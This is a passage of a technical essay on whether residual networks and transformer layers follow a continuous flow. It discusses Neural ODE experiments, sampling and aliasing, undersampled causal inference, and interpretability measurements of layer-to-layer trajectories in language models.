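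The step size used in training also affected the paths. On the particle task, a model trained with steps of 1/8 had paths that crossed, while one trained with steps of 1/256 had smooth paths that did not. Accuracy measured with the training solver showed no clear dependence on step size, so the usual test score could not be used to tell which models followed a flow.

A more accurate solver can make a model worse. For example, suppose the true equation is dx/ds = −x, and a network is trained only to map 1 to 0.368 over one unit of depth, using a single Euler step. It must learn the update −0.632x, because 1 − 0.632 = 0.368. This differs from the true rate, −x, because training has compensated for the error of the single Euler step. With the learned rule, two half-steps therefore give 0.468, and ever finer steps approach 0.531, moving further from 0.368.

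Training with a more accurate solver leaves less solver error for the learned rate to correct for. A network trained to make the same jump in one RK4 step would learn a rate of about −1.02x. Solving with that rate in very fine steps gives 0.360, still close to the correct 0.368.

Queiruga and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained to predict a swinging pendulum's angle and speed one time step ahead. Some networks were built around Euler's method and others around better solvers such as RK4. At the time step used in the data, the Euler-trained and RK4-trained networks both followed the true motion closely. When the researchers halved the time step, the RK4-trained network stayed accurate but the Euler-trained one diverged. Halving the step in an ordinary Euler simulation of the pendulum's known equation made it more accurate, as expected.

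They then turned to image recognition, treating the weights as a function of depth that stays constant within each layer's share of the network. This let them double the number of steps by applying every layer twice at half strength. With Euler's method and one step per layer, their model was an ordinary ResNet. It reached 93.84 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even small changes to the number of steps sharply increased its errors, and switching to a different solver was catastrophic.

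The version trained with RK4 averaged 93.57 percent and was far more tolerant of changes to the solver and the number of steps. One trained copy scored 93.70 percent with 32 steps in each of its three blocks. Without retraining, it scored 93.55 percent when Euler's method replaced RK4, and 93.44 percent with another fourth-order solver and 11 steps per block. With six steps per block, it scored 92.28 percent.

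These results show that engineers can train a network to follow a flow, though this takes more computation. RK4 evaluates each layer's function four times per step, and training took about 608 minutes, against 295 for the Euler version, even though the researchers started with few steps and added more during training. Queiruga and colleagues conclude that ordinary ResNets do not represent continuous systems in any meaningful sense. Their tests support this for the networks they trained, but a few image models are not enough to show whether it holds for every architecture.

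Sander and colleagues did find that some residual networks tolerated extra depth when all the blocks within a stage shared the same weights. They trained these networks with four blocks per stage on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, then transferred the weights to deeper networks without retraining. Accuracy stayed above 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95.25 before the transfer, and above 72 percent on ImageNet, compared with 73.1. Sharing weights removes the differences between neighbouring layers that can make C grow with depth. Transformers normally have separate weights for each layer, so this result does not directly apply to them.

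### What trained weights do as networks get deeper

Researchers can also train the same kind of network at increasing depths and see whether it approaches a continuous flow. To approach a Neural ODE, a network with N layers needs updates that shrink in proportion to 1/N and weights that become a smooth function of depth. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) tested whether training produces both. They trained simple residual networks with up to 10,321 layers on an artificial task and a reduced version of the handwritten digits dataset, and image networks with up to 121 layers on CIFAR-10.

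The outcome depended on the network's design, but none of the designs behaved as the Neural ODE theory assumes. The simple networks used either tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, or ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and so has a corner at zero.

In the tanh networks, neighbouring layers ended up with similar weights, although the training procedure did not explicitly favour this. On the artificial task, the factor that multiplies each update shrank roughly as N^−0.7 and the weights as N^−0.3. Cohen and colleagues prove that a network with this kind of scaling approaches a flow of the form dx/ds = A(s)x + b(s). The tanh drops out because, as the weights shrink, its inputs approach zero, where its curve is almost a straight line. The limiting flow can therefore only apply a linear map to its input and add a constant.

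In the ReLU networks, the weights jumped from layer to layer, and their running total looked like a random walk. The weights are fixed by the time the network runs, so nothing random happens then, but they vary with depth as irregularly as noise. The natural description is a stochastic differential equation, the kind physicists use for a pollen grain jostled by water molecules. Its paths are continuous but too jagged to have a definite speed. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind exists for smooth activation functions under suitable assumptions, but they leave the ReLU case open.

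When Cohen and colleagues removed the irregular part of the weights from networks trained on the artificial task, the training loss rose about tenfold for the ReLU networks but did not change for the tanh networks. If a deep network behaved like the ReLU ones, its states could follow a continuous path that was still too irregular for tools that need a velocity or a curvature.

The image networks approached neither kind of equation. Their largest weights were hardly smaller in deeper networks, and the pattern suggested that a few large weights accounted for much of the networks' computation, so some layers would still make sizeable jumps however many layers there were. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) extends this research to how gradients are calculated during training, deriving a large-depth limit for each pattern of scaling.

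Sander and colleagues' positive theorem concerns the simplest residual networks, whose updates are linear: f(x, θ) = θx. The starting weights must be small, differ between neighbouring layers by no more than a constant divided by N, and approach a fixed function of depth as N grows. The network must also start close to a solution. For data with a variance of 1 in every direction, the starting loss must be below about 0.0016. The theorem also assumes an idealised form of training that adjusts the weights in infinitely small steps.

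Under these conditions, neighbouring layers stay similar throughout training. They receive nearly the same state and error signal, so training adjusts them in nearly the same way. The weights approach a function that changes at a limited rate with depth, and the network's output approaches that of a Neural ODE with an error proportional to 1/N. But engineers usually start each layer with independent random weights, which violates the condition on neighbours before training begins.

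Sander and colleagues left nonlinear updates for later work. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) supports the claim that trained residual networks and Neural ODEs can coincide in the limit of large depth. It includes a starting point where the two match trivially because every update is zero, so the state never moves and the network obeys dx/ds = 0. Whether they still match after training is a harder question.

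The theorems by Cohen and colleagues and by Sander and colleagues do not cover attention, and they describe what happens as the number of layers grows without limit. A transformer with 32 layers has a fixed depth, and its designers did not choose its weights to approximate an equation. A researcher could still apply the step-refinement test by running each layer twice at half strength, without retraining, and comparing the next-token probabilities with the original model's. A large change would count against a flow in which the weights stay constant across each layer's share of the depth. As with the alternating weights, a flow that behaves differently between the layers might still fit.

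## The view that observed processes are known only through samples

Many different continuous paths can pass through the same set of computed states. The same is true of readings of planets and the weather, so some people doubt that any record made at separate points can show whether a process changes in steps.

### Ashby's defence of finite steps

The psychiatrist Ashby (1956) made an early version of this argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. He describes a machine by a transformation, a table or formula that gives the next state for each present state. For example, if bacteria double every hour, their number follows the rule n′ = 2n.

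Ashby accepts that many changes are continuous, such as the earth's motion through space and the darkening of a sunbather's skin. He still assumes finite steps, because readers can then settle the important questions by counting. He thinks this loses nothing, because someone interested in continuous change can work out what happens with steps of one size, then with smaller and smaller steps until the trend is clear.

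Ashby later takes up the objection that most machines run smoothly. He replies that "in natural phenomena the observations are almost invariably made at discrete intervals", and that the continuity people ascribe to natural events "has often been put there by the observer's imagination". Nobody has observed such an event at infinitely many points. The observer records the system at separate points and the transformation represents it the same way, so he sees no real conflict between the two.

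Ashby is defending a method when he claims that a description in steps fits the observations. The earth could still move smoothly between them. His argument also doesn't support inferring from a list of layer states that a network moves in steps. But the case for steps in a network rests on its program, which computes nothing between one operation and the next, and Ashby's point about observations doesn't affect that case.

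Ashby also says that the difference between smooth and stepwise change has no real importance because the steps can be as small as anyone likes, but this is true only if the steps used are small enough. Lesne (2007), in *The discrete versus continuous controversy in physics*, gives the example of a pendulum that moves regularly. One common way of calculating its motion in finite steps produces chaos once the steps exceed a critical size. Someone who assumed that the pendulum itself followed this stepwise rule would predict chaotic motion that never occurs.

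### What longer gaps leave open

Ashby shows that an observer who records only every second state of a machine sees the effect of applying its transformation twice. For the rule n′ = 2n − 3, two applications give 2(2n − 3) − 3, or 4n − 9, and three give 8n − 21.

Working backwards is harder, because more than one rule can lead to 4n − 9. The rule n′ = −2n + 9 does so too, since −2(−2n + 9) + 9 = 4n − 9. Here are both rules starting from 4:

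| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n′ = 2n − 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| n′ = −2n + 9 | 4 | 1 | 7 | −5 | 19 |

One machine's values climb steadily, while the other's swing more and more widely around 3. An observer who records every second step gets 4, 7 and 19 from both.

If the process might be continuous, infinitely many paths fit the same readings. Suppose a smooth path p(s) passes through a reading at every whole number s. The path p(s) + c · sin(πs) passes through the same readings for any c, because sin(πs) is zero at every whole number. The two paths are almost the same if c is 0.01, but if c is 1,000 they differ by as much as 1,000 between readings. Taking more readings at whole numbers will never reveal the difference.

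The measurement argument therefore shows that readings at separate moments are not enough to determine what, if anything, happened between them. To decide that, an observer needs other knowledge, such as a law of physics, a limit on how fast the system can change, or the program a machine is running.

### Fields on the limits of measurement

Fields (1989), in *Consequences of nonclassical measurement for the algorithmic description of continuous dynamical systems*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He set out to show that neural networks running in continuous time can compute only what a universal Turing machine can, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Several researchers had suggested that such networks might compute things that no ordinary computer can.

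Fields says that a state of one system is measurable if a second system can interact with the first and end up in a particular state only when the first is in the state being measured. For example, a thermometer's mercury reaches the 20-degree mark only if the room is at 20 degrees. Someone then has to measure the mercury's position, and so on. In practice, he says, this chain stops with a person who simply sees that something has changed.

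Fields calls a measurement "classical" if it doesn't change how the system later behaves. With such measurements, an observer could measure a continuous system as finely as she liked, and Fields points out two awkward results. One is that she could interpret the system as running any program. A ball rolling across a table passes through so many distinguishable positions that she could match each step of a spell-checker to one of them. Nothing about the ball would make this interpretation better than another, so she could only stipulate which algorithm it runs.

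The other result is that the observer could simulate the ball's motion exactly at whatever resolution she had measured it, but any particular simulation would have gaps in which behaviour of any complexity could occur. Finer measurements would make the gaps smaller, but behaviour of any complexity could still occur in them. The system's underlying behaviour would seem to be both accessible and permanently inaccessible, which Fields calls a paradox.

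He avoids this problem by giving up the assumption that measurement changes nothing. A measurement transfers energy, and a more precise one transfers more. Once this energy is comparable to the difference in energy between the states being measured, the measurement affects what the system does next. This limits how finely an observer can measure without disturbing the system, so she can identify only a finite number of states along any path.

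Beyond that limit, she can give only the probability of each possible next state. An ordinary computer can calculate these probabilities, so Fields concludes that continuous systems have no extra computing power. If she could measure with infinite precision, every next state would be equally probable and she would learn nothing about the future from her measurement. Ashby said that observers often supply the continuity, but Fields holds that "there are no underlying dynamics", only observable ones, and so nothing behind the observations that could be continuous.

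### Schonbein's reply

The philosopher Whit Schonbein criticised this argument in *Cognition and the Power of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2005). Shores (2009) summarises his reconstruction of it in *Argument from Noise, 4. Three Arguments, 4.2 Argument from Measure*. In this reconstruction, to treat a physical system as running a program, someone has to measure the system's states and match them to the program's. Measuring adds energy, and a more precise measurement is more likely to change what happens next. Precision therefore has an upper limit, so the match can include only finitely many states, and so a Turing machine can compute anything the system computes.

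One of Schonbein's objections is that Fields's conclusion must be false, because analogue neural networks with exact real-number weights can compute functions that Turing machines cannot. This mathematical result is about idealised networks, and it would count against Fields only if a physical device could use weights with infinitely many exact digits, which Fields would deny. Schonbein also thinks noise limits real analogue networks to what ordinary computers can compute.

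His other, more damaging objection is that states nobody can measure may still affect the system's behaviour. He says that to infer that they have no effect is "to confuse our metaphysics with our epistemology", or what exists with what people can find out. Shores gives the example of two rivers that merge. Nobody can measure exactly how much water each one carries, but the river below the junction still carries the exact total.

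Chaotic systems make the objection stronger, because differences too small to measure can grow. Two atmospheric states that no instrument could tell apart might lead to sunshine in one case and a storm in the other a few weeks later. Fields could describe them as one measured state with a certain probability of a storm, and that might be the best forecast anyone could make. But the forecast's success wouldn't show that the two states were the same to begin with.

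Fields has a reply from quantum physics, where experiments support the claim that probabilities completely describe what anyone can observe. He notes that every testable prediction of the rival classical theories had so far proved false. But this evidence concerns particular physical systems, and the fact that every record has gaps would not justify his conclusion on its own.

Schonbein's objection applies to digital networks as well, because an activation that no researcher reads still affects the output.

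### When samples determine everything between them

Samples can be enough to recover the whole of a continuous signal if it is known to have no frequencies above a certain limit. Engineers treat a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. According to the sampling theorem, which Lesne credits to Nyquist and Shannon, readings taken at a rate of more than twice that limit determine the signal completely. For example, a compact disc stores 44,100 readings per second, which is enough for frequencies below 22,050 cycles per second and so covers human hearing, which stops at about 20,000.

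If the readings xₙ are one unit apart, and every frequency in the signal is below half a cycle per unit, the value at any moment s is

x(s) = Σ xₙ · sin(π(s − n)) / (π(s − n))

where the sum runs over all the readings, and the fraction counts as 1 when s equals n. Each reading contributes a ripple that has its full height at its own moment and is zero at every other reading. Halfway between two readings, each of them has a weight of about 0.637, the next one out on either side has a weight of about −0.212, and the weights continue to shrink. The value there is usually different from the average of the two neighbours.

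The limit on frequency is called the band limit, and the theorem fails without it. The wave sin(πs) goes through exactly half a cycle per unit, just too fast for the formula, and it is zero at every reading. This is why any amount of it could be added in the earlier example without changing the readings. The readings cannot establish that a signal meets the band limit, so sound engineers enforce it by filtering out high frequencies before they take any readings. The readings don't have to be evenly spaced, as long as there are enough of them on average.

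When the readings are too far apart, a fast signal can look exactly like a slower one. Engineers call this aliasing. Imagine a wheel with one red spoke and a camera that takes a picture once per second. One wheel makes a quarter turn forward each second, and another makes a three-quarter turn backward. The table gives the direction of the red spoke, in degrees:

| Seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
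|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn forward | 0 | 45 | 90 | 135 | 180 |
| Three-quarter turn backward | 0 | 225 | 90 | 315 | 180 |

The camera takes its pictures at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, so the two films are identical, even though the spokes point in opposite directions halfway between pictures. A wheel that makes one and a quarter turns forward each second would produce the same film. If the viewer knows that the wheel turns steadily and makes less than half a turn per second in either direction, only a quarter turn forward per second fits the film.

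The theorem is of little use for the states between a transformer's layers. It assumes a limit on how fast the signal varies between readings, but a transformer has no values between those readings to which a limit could apply. The formula also assumes an infinite series of readings in both directions, whereas a model with 32 layers has 33 residual-stream states per token, one before the first layer and one after each layer.

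Aliasing matters when a researcher skips layers, because the skipped states exist. Suppose one entry in a token's vector alternates between 1 and −1 from layer to layer. If the researcher records every second layer, the entry will seem constant. She can check for this by recording every layer on a few inputs before deciding how many to skip.

An observer can sometimes choose when to record a process to suit the question. Lesne describes Poincaré's method for studying planetary motion, which records the state only when the path crosses a chosen surface. A repeating orbit crosses the surface at the same point each time, and it is stable if nearby paths cross closer and closer to that point. This sparse record can therefore show whether an orbit is stable, but it omits the orbit's shape between crossings and the time each circuit takes. Lesne warns that if there is no upper limit on how long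 a circuit can take, the record can badly misrepresent how long the system's past affects its behaviour.

A frictionless billiard ball is an even simpler case. It travels in a straight line at constant speed between cushions, so its position and velocity at each collision determine the rest of its path. An observer can reconstruct the path from a list of these values only because they already know how the ball moves between collisions.

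### Steps that no flow can produce

A record can sometimes rule out a particular kind of continuous process. For example, no flow on a line can produce the map x → −x, because the map reverses the order of any two numbers, and their paths would have to cross.

In a plane, a flow can produce it easily by rotating every point half a turn. A point that starts at (x, 0) is at

(x · cos(πs), x · sin(πs))

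after s units of time, and reaches (−x, 0) when s is 1. Halfway through, the point that started at 1 is at (0, 1) and the one that started at −1 is at (0, −1). An observer who recorded only the first coordinate would think they had collided at zero. A rotation in the opposite direction gives the same result, so even someone who knows that the points move in a plane cannot tell from the map which way they turned.

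The second dimension helps because a flow can stretch, squeeze or turn a small region but can never turn it into its mirror image. This means that the determinant of the map's derivative must be positive. The determinant is −1 for x → −x on a line, but (−1) × (−1) = 1 for half a turn in a plane. The reflection that sends (x, y) to (−x, y) has a determinant of −1, so it needs a third dimension, just as someone has to lift a paper cut-out of a left hand off the table to make it look like a right hand.

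Flows also cannot merge states, because running a flow backwards recovers where each state came from. The map x → x² sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so no flow on the line can produce it.

But if any larger space is allowed, a continuous process can reproduce almost any map. For a smooth function g, we can add a second coordinate that starts at zero, keep x fixed, and let the second coordinate change at the rate g(x). After one unit of time the state is (x, g(x)), and the second coordinate is the desired output. This works for x², for −x and for the function computed by practically any layer of a network. We therefore learn almost nothing about a layer from the fact that some flow in a larger space could have produced its output.

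Lesne describes another construction of this kind, called a special flow, which adds a clock to a stepwise rule. The state stays the same while the clock runs, then jumps to its next value when the clock returns to zero. For a transformer, the state after layer 7 would stay fixed until the clock reset, and the state after layer 8 would then replace it. This construction defines a state at every moment of continuous time, but only the clock changes between steps.

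Adding a variable is more informative when the original description leaves something out. *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, a summary of his third chapter, gives the example of a pendulum. Its angle alone doesn't determine its next angle, because the pendulum passes through the same angle when swinging left and when swinging right. The angle and the angular velocity together do determine it. A physicist therefore has a good reason to add velocity, and can measure it separately.

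A transformer needs no such hidden variable, because the weights and all the tokens' states already determine what the next layer produces. If a researcher records only one token's state, her description lacks the other tokens' states, but she could have recorded those too.

### How skipped steps distort causes

Gaps in the record can also mislead researchers about which parts of a system affect which others. In *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, Danks and Plis (2013) study systems in which every direct effect takes one step but the observer records less often than once per step. They mention fMRI brain scanning and climate research as examples.

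Suppose A acts on B, and B acts on C one step later. An observer who records every second step will find that A predicts the next recorded value of C, so A seems to act on C directly. B is also recorded but seems to play no part, because its effect on C is over before the next reading. If the observer records every third step, the record shows no causal links at all.

Danks and Plis show that when an observer records every u-th step, an arrow from one variable to another appears only if the true system contains a route of exactly u arrows from the first to the second. The route can pass through the same variable more than once. They also prove that if a system has no loops, every one-way arrow disappears once the gap between recordings is longer than the longest route.

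New links can also appear. If A acts on both B and D, and the observer misses the value of A that affected them, B and D will be correlated with no visible cause. The observer can draw a two-headed arrow between B and D to show that something outside the record acted on both.

Loops can reverse the apparent direction of causes. Suppose A acts on B, B on C, and C on A. Danks and Plis's rule gives these results:

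| Recorded steps | Apparent causes |
|---|---|
| Every step | A → B, B → C, C → A |
| Every second step | B → A, C → B, A → C |
| Every third step | Each variable acts only on itself |
| Every fourth step | A → B, B → C, C → A |

Recording only every second step makes every arrow point the wrong way, just as the wheel could seem to turn backward. The arrows point the right way again if only every fourth step is recorded, but each then represents a chain of four effects.

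If one variable in a loop also acts on itself, a long enough gap between readings makes every variable in the loop seem to act on every other. Danks and Plis show that for a group of n variables connected by loops, a gap of 2(n − 1) steps is always enough for this to happen, so a group of four needs at most six. The observer can still tell which variables belong to the group, but not how they are connected.

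A sparse record is therefore not enough, in general, to identify a single causal structure. In *Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning*, Plis, Danks and colleagues (2015) present three algorithms that instead find all the structures that could have produced the data, even when the number of steps the observer missed is unknown. In *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs*, Abavisani, Danks and Plis (2022) continue this work and warn that a mismatch between the speed of the causes and the speed of measurement can produce highly misleading results.

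These theorems don't apply directly to a transformer's layers, because they assume that the same causal pattern repeats at every step, while each layer has its own weights. The residual stream also carries information forward, so each variable in the example would affect itself as well as the next one. A researcher who recorded every second layer would find the true arrows from A to B and from B to C, along with an extra one from A to C. She couldn't tell from this record whether A affects C directly or only through B, but she could find out by reading the layer in between or by holding B fixed while changing A.

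### Reading a network without disturbing it

Fields uses computers as his example of devices built to allow classical measurement. A running program can print the value of a variable without changing what the program does next. A thermometer, by contrast, takes a little heat from the water it measures, and Fields says most measurements of living things disturb them in some way.

The same is true of activations. Software records an activation by copying a number that the chip has already computed, and the next sublayer uses the same number it would have used without the recording. Recording takes time and memory, but neither is an input to the model. Fields's argument that measurement must disturb the system therefore doesn't apply to reading a digital network. The physics he describes still applies to the electrons in the chip, but digital circuits correct such small disturbances.

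Fast kernels may never store some intermediate results, such as the full table of attention weights. A researcher who wants to record them may need to use a different kernel, which can change the last digits of the output. She can detect this by comparing the logits with and without recording.

Researchers can also record every step of a model's computation. If they have the weights, they can run the same prompt again and read the layers they skipped the first time, whereas nobody can recover the readings a brain scanner was too slow to take. Gaps in the record of a model come from the researchers' choice of what to save, usually because saving everything takes too much storage or produces more data than they can analyse.

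If she has saved the state of every token after layer 7, she can compute all the later states from the weights without running the whole model again. She cannot always work backwards to layer 6, because a layer may turn two different states into the same result.

The claim that people know every process only through samples is wrong about a network whose program and weights are available, because researchers know the rule that produces its states as well as the states themselves. They can read the rule in the code, whereas Ashby's observer has to guess it from what the machine does. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet and sees only its text is closer to the position of Ashby's observer.

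Having the rule doesn't make every sparse record informative, though. A study that looks for patterns in the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24 uses only those activations, even if the weights are stored on the same computer. Many different sequences of updates could connect the three states, and researchers can't tell which one occurred without looking at the layers in between.

The other part of the argument that still holds concerns the choice of description. Lesne says that discrete and continuous features coexist in every natural phenomenon, and that the right model depends on the scale of observation. Water consists of separate molecules, but engineers describe its flow with continuous quantities such as density and pressure. They can do this because they average over regions much larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, but much smaller than the distances over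 which density or temperature varies. Each region contains so many molecules that the behaviour of any one hardly matters.

A smooth curve might describe a network's layers in the same way. A researcher could fit the curve to the even-numbered layers and see how well it predicts the odd-numbered ones, which she can read directly. But a model with 32 layers doesn't have many small steps to average over, so a smooth description would work only if each layer changed the state slightly and in much the same direction as the layer before.

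## Whether the layers of trained language models follow a smooth path

Researchers have measured how far each layer moves a trained language model's internal state, and whether successive layers move it in similar directions. Several of their results seem to strongly support a smooth path, but some would be similar for a network whose layers did unrelated things.

### How closely neighbouring states resemble each other

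*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a system that evolves with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts ran the model on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and recorded the last token's vector before every attention sublayer and every MLP, which gave 64 states of 4,096 numbers each. For each of the 4,096 entries, they calculated the correlation across samples between its values at consecutive recording points. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the early layers and rose with depth, which they describe as strong continuity.

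However, high correlations are hard to avoid in a residual stream, because every sublayer adds its output to the existing value. If an update is uncorrelated with the value it changes, and its standard deviation across samples is three quarters as large, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. A large, unrelated change can therefore still produce a correlation high enough to suggest continuity.

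The rise with depth could have a similar cause. In a random walk, where the state is the sum of unrelated updates of equal size, the correlation between the state after n updates and the next state is √(n/(n + 1)). That is 0.82 after two updates, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after sixty. Llama's updates differ in size, so the calculation doesn't describe the model, but it shows that correlations can start high and rise without a smooth path.

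Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how far the state moved at each step. This distance was fairly constant in the early layers and then increased, most steeply in the last third of the model. The cosine similarity of successive states rose over the same layers. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and ranges from 1 if they point the same way to 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It can rise while the steps get longer because the state vectors also grow. The MLPs changed the direction of the state more than attention did, so the path alternates between larger and smaller turns.

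In a further experiment, they moved the state to a different place at various depths and followed it through the next 12 sublayers. When they moved it in the first layer or at layer 7, it drifted back towards its original position. In later layers it also moved systematically, but not back to that position. They call these dynamics "attractor-like" and the result preliminary. Even a firm result would not settle whether the state changes continuously, because a rule that works in separate steps can also have attractors. For example, a rule that halves a number at every step draws all numbers towards zero.

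### One equation for thousands of trajectories

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further and fitted an equation that treats depth as continuous. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and a state of 1,024 numbers for each token. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and recorded the state of each piece's last token after every layer. Most of the trajectories ran close together.

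Their model predicts a later state from an earlier one. It first expresses the earlier state in terms of the directions along which the states at that layer vary most. It then scales each component by the factor by which the collection of states as a whhas stretched, and rotates the result to match the main directions at the later layer. The difference between the predicted and true states looked like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The variance of each entry was roughly 0.64 · e^(0.18t), where t is the number of the later layer, so it doubled about every four layers.

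The noise stands for everything that a linear prediction from one token's state leaves out. It does not mean that the model behaves randomly, since the text fully determines the true trajectories. With the noise included, simulated trajectories that started at layer 12 spread out over the next four layers much as the real ones did.

Sarfati and colleagues interpolated the rotations and stretching factors between layers to get a continuous path. They say that the in-between positions have no interpretive value, and that the result depends on the interpolation method because there is no true value between layers. Their equation is a compact summary of the computed states, like a smooth curve drawn through a bank balance that changes only at midnight.

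The noise formula also gives a reason not to assume the path is smooth. In the formula, the size of the error depends on the layer being predicted but not on how far back the prediction starts. Predicting layer 13 from layer 12 should therefore leave as large an error as predicting it from layer 2, whereas on a smooth path predictions should improve as the gap shrinks. Sarfati and colleagues describe the formula as a minimal one that ignores some variation, so the real errors may shrink with the gap. Even so, a good fit to the overall spread of thousands of trajectories does not show that any single trajectory is smooth.

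The regular motion is a result of training, not just of adding one vector to another. When Sarfati and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the noise was no longer bell-shaped and grew differently. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12 and just spread out around that point.

### Whether successive layers pull the same way

States can stay similar even if each update undoes part of the last, so a better test of smoothness compares the updates themselves. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined 38 models from several organisations. To calculate one of their measures, the line-shape score, they scale every layer's update to length 1, lay the updates end to end, and divide the number of layers by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores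 1. The average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for the same kinds of models with random weights, so training makes the paths straighter.

The paths are still far from straight. In a model with 32 layers, a score of 4.25 means that 32 steps of length 1 end only 7.5 units from where they began. Steps in unrelated directions would typically end about 5.7 units away. A distance of 7.5 requires an average cosine similarity of only about 0.025 between two updates, so a typical pair is almost perpendicular. Neighbouring updates could be more aligned than this if distant ones are less aligned. The score also measures straightness rather than smoothness. For example, 32 short steps around a circle would follow a smooth curve and return to the start, giving an infinite score.

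Aubry and colleagues report that trained models are also more regular in how the state's length changes. In most of them, it grew by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer. Either a flow or a stepwise rule could produce this growth.

Aubry and colleagues' main finding concerns how neighbouring layers transform small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the layer's update would change if the incoming vector changed slightly. They left out the part of the state that each layer carries forward, which is the same in every layer and would have made all layers look alike.

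Every such matrix amplifies some input directions more than others and sends each one to a particular output direction. Aubry and colleagues tested whether the most amplified directions from one layer also described how another layer works. In trained models they often did, but in models with random weights they did not. The researchers call this agreement coupling. It grew during the training of three Pythia models, with 1 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights. Models with stronger coupling also tended to score better on standard benchmarks, and differences in coupling accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in score among models without fine-tuning.

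This is the best evidence so far that neighbouring transformer layers do related things, which Sander and colleagues' results require of a network that stays close to a flow. But the evidence is incomplete because the coupling measure ignores signs. If layer 12's Jacobian were exactly the negative of layer 11's, so that one layer increased whatever the other reduced, the two would count as perfectly coupled. For a smooth path, neighbouring layers must share directions and push the same way along them with similar strength.

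A widely quoted figure from Anderson's *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) seems to show that successive movements of the state point in partly opposite directions. Anderson analysed more than 25,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The average cosine similarity between successive movements was about −0.4 in every subject and for both models. Anderson interprets this as a zigzag that may come from attention and MLPs working against each other.

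Anderson recorded only the last layer, once for each generated token, so the figure describes how that layer's state changes from one token to the next, not how the state changes between layers. It cannot show how attention and the MLPs affect each other across layers. Even unrelated states would give a negative value. For three such states a, b and c, the movements b − a and c − b tend to point in opposite directions, because b is added in one and subtracted in the other. In a space with many dimensions, their cosine similarity would be about −0.5. The value of −0.4 is close to this, so it is not evidence against a smooth path through the layers.

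### A small part that jumps

The similarity of neighbouring states and the low agreement between updates are compatible, because most of a state can stay the same while a small but important part changes abruptly. Take a vector with two entries, where the first is always 10 and the second switches between 1 and −1:

| Layer | State | Cosine similarity with the previous state | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
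| 7 | (10, 1) | – | – |
| 8 | (10, −1) | 0.98 | (0, −2) |
| 9 | (10, 1) | 0.98 | (0, 2) |

The state barely changes from layer to layer, but each layer's update exactly reverses the previous one, so consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of −1. If later layers don't use the first entry and choose between "yes" and "no" by the sign of the second, the model's answer changes at every layer, even though a plot of the whole state would show a point that is almost still.

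In real models, too, much of the trajectory is shared across inputs. Sarfati and colleagues fed GPT-2 sequences of random tokens and found that the trajectories clustered around a path similar to the one for Thoreau's prose. A linear classifier could separate the two sets at every layer, so the states did differ between prose and random tokens, but as an offset from the shared path. Measurements that mostly reflect this path are of little use for studying how the meaning of a particular text changes with depth.

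*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tries to separate the bulk of each layer's update from the rest. For a given token's state at one layer, Yoo found the 64 most similar states from other texts and fitted a linear map from those states to their states at the next layer. The map takes only one token's state as input, so it cannot use the surrounding text. Its prediction pointed in almost the same direction as the real update, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from that direction.

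Yoo then replaced a layer's real output with the prediction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Worse predictions generally changed the probabilities more. The rank correlation between prediction error and the change in probabilities, averaged over layers, was 0.32 for DistilGPT2, between 0.80 and 0.91 for four Pythia models, and 0.61 and 0.87 for two Mamba models, which don't use attention. The largest of the seven models has 1.4 billion weights.

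Yoo concludes that most of an update re-expresses what is already there, and that the important computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlations only partly support this, because a bigger error of any kind would usually change the output more. If random errors of the same sizes had less effect, that would show that the remainder's effect is not due to its size alone. The correlation was also only 0.06 in the cases where the linear map fitted worst, which is where the remainder is largest.

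A well-fitting map doesn't show that a layer is a small step, either. The rule that turns (10, 1) into (10, −1) is a linear map, so Yoo's method would fit it perfectly, yet it is the kind of jump that a smooth path rules out. The method tests whether similar inputs get similar updates, not whether the state changes gradually from layer to layer. The experiment does show that researchers cannot judge an approximation by how much of the state it gets right. They have to run the approximate state through the rest of the model and check how much the output changes.

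### Stages and sudden large values

A flow's rule can change with depth as long as it changes gradually. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that language models have distinct stages. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, without retraining. The models kept between 72 and 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the middle layers did much less harm than changes to the first and last ones. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages: the model first combines raw tokens into larger units, then builds features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction.

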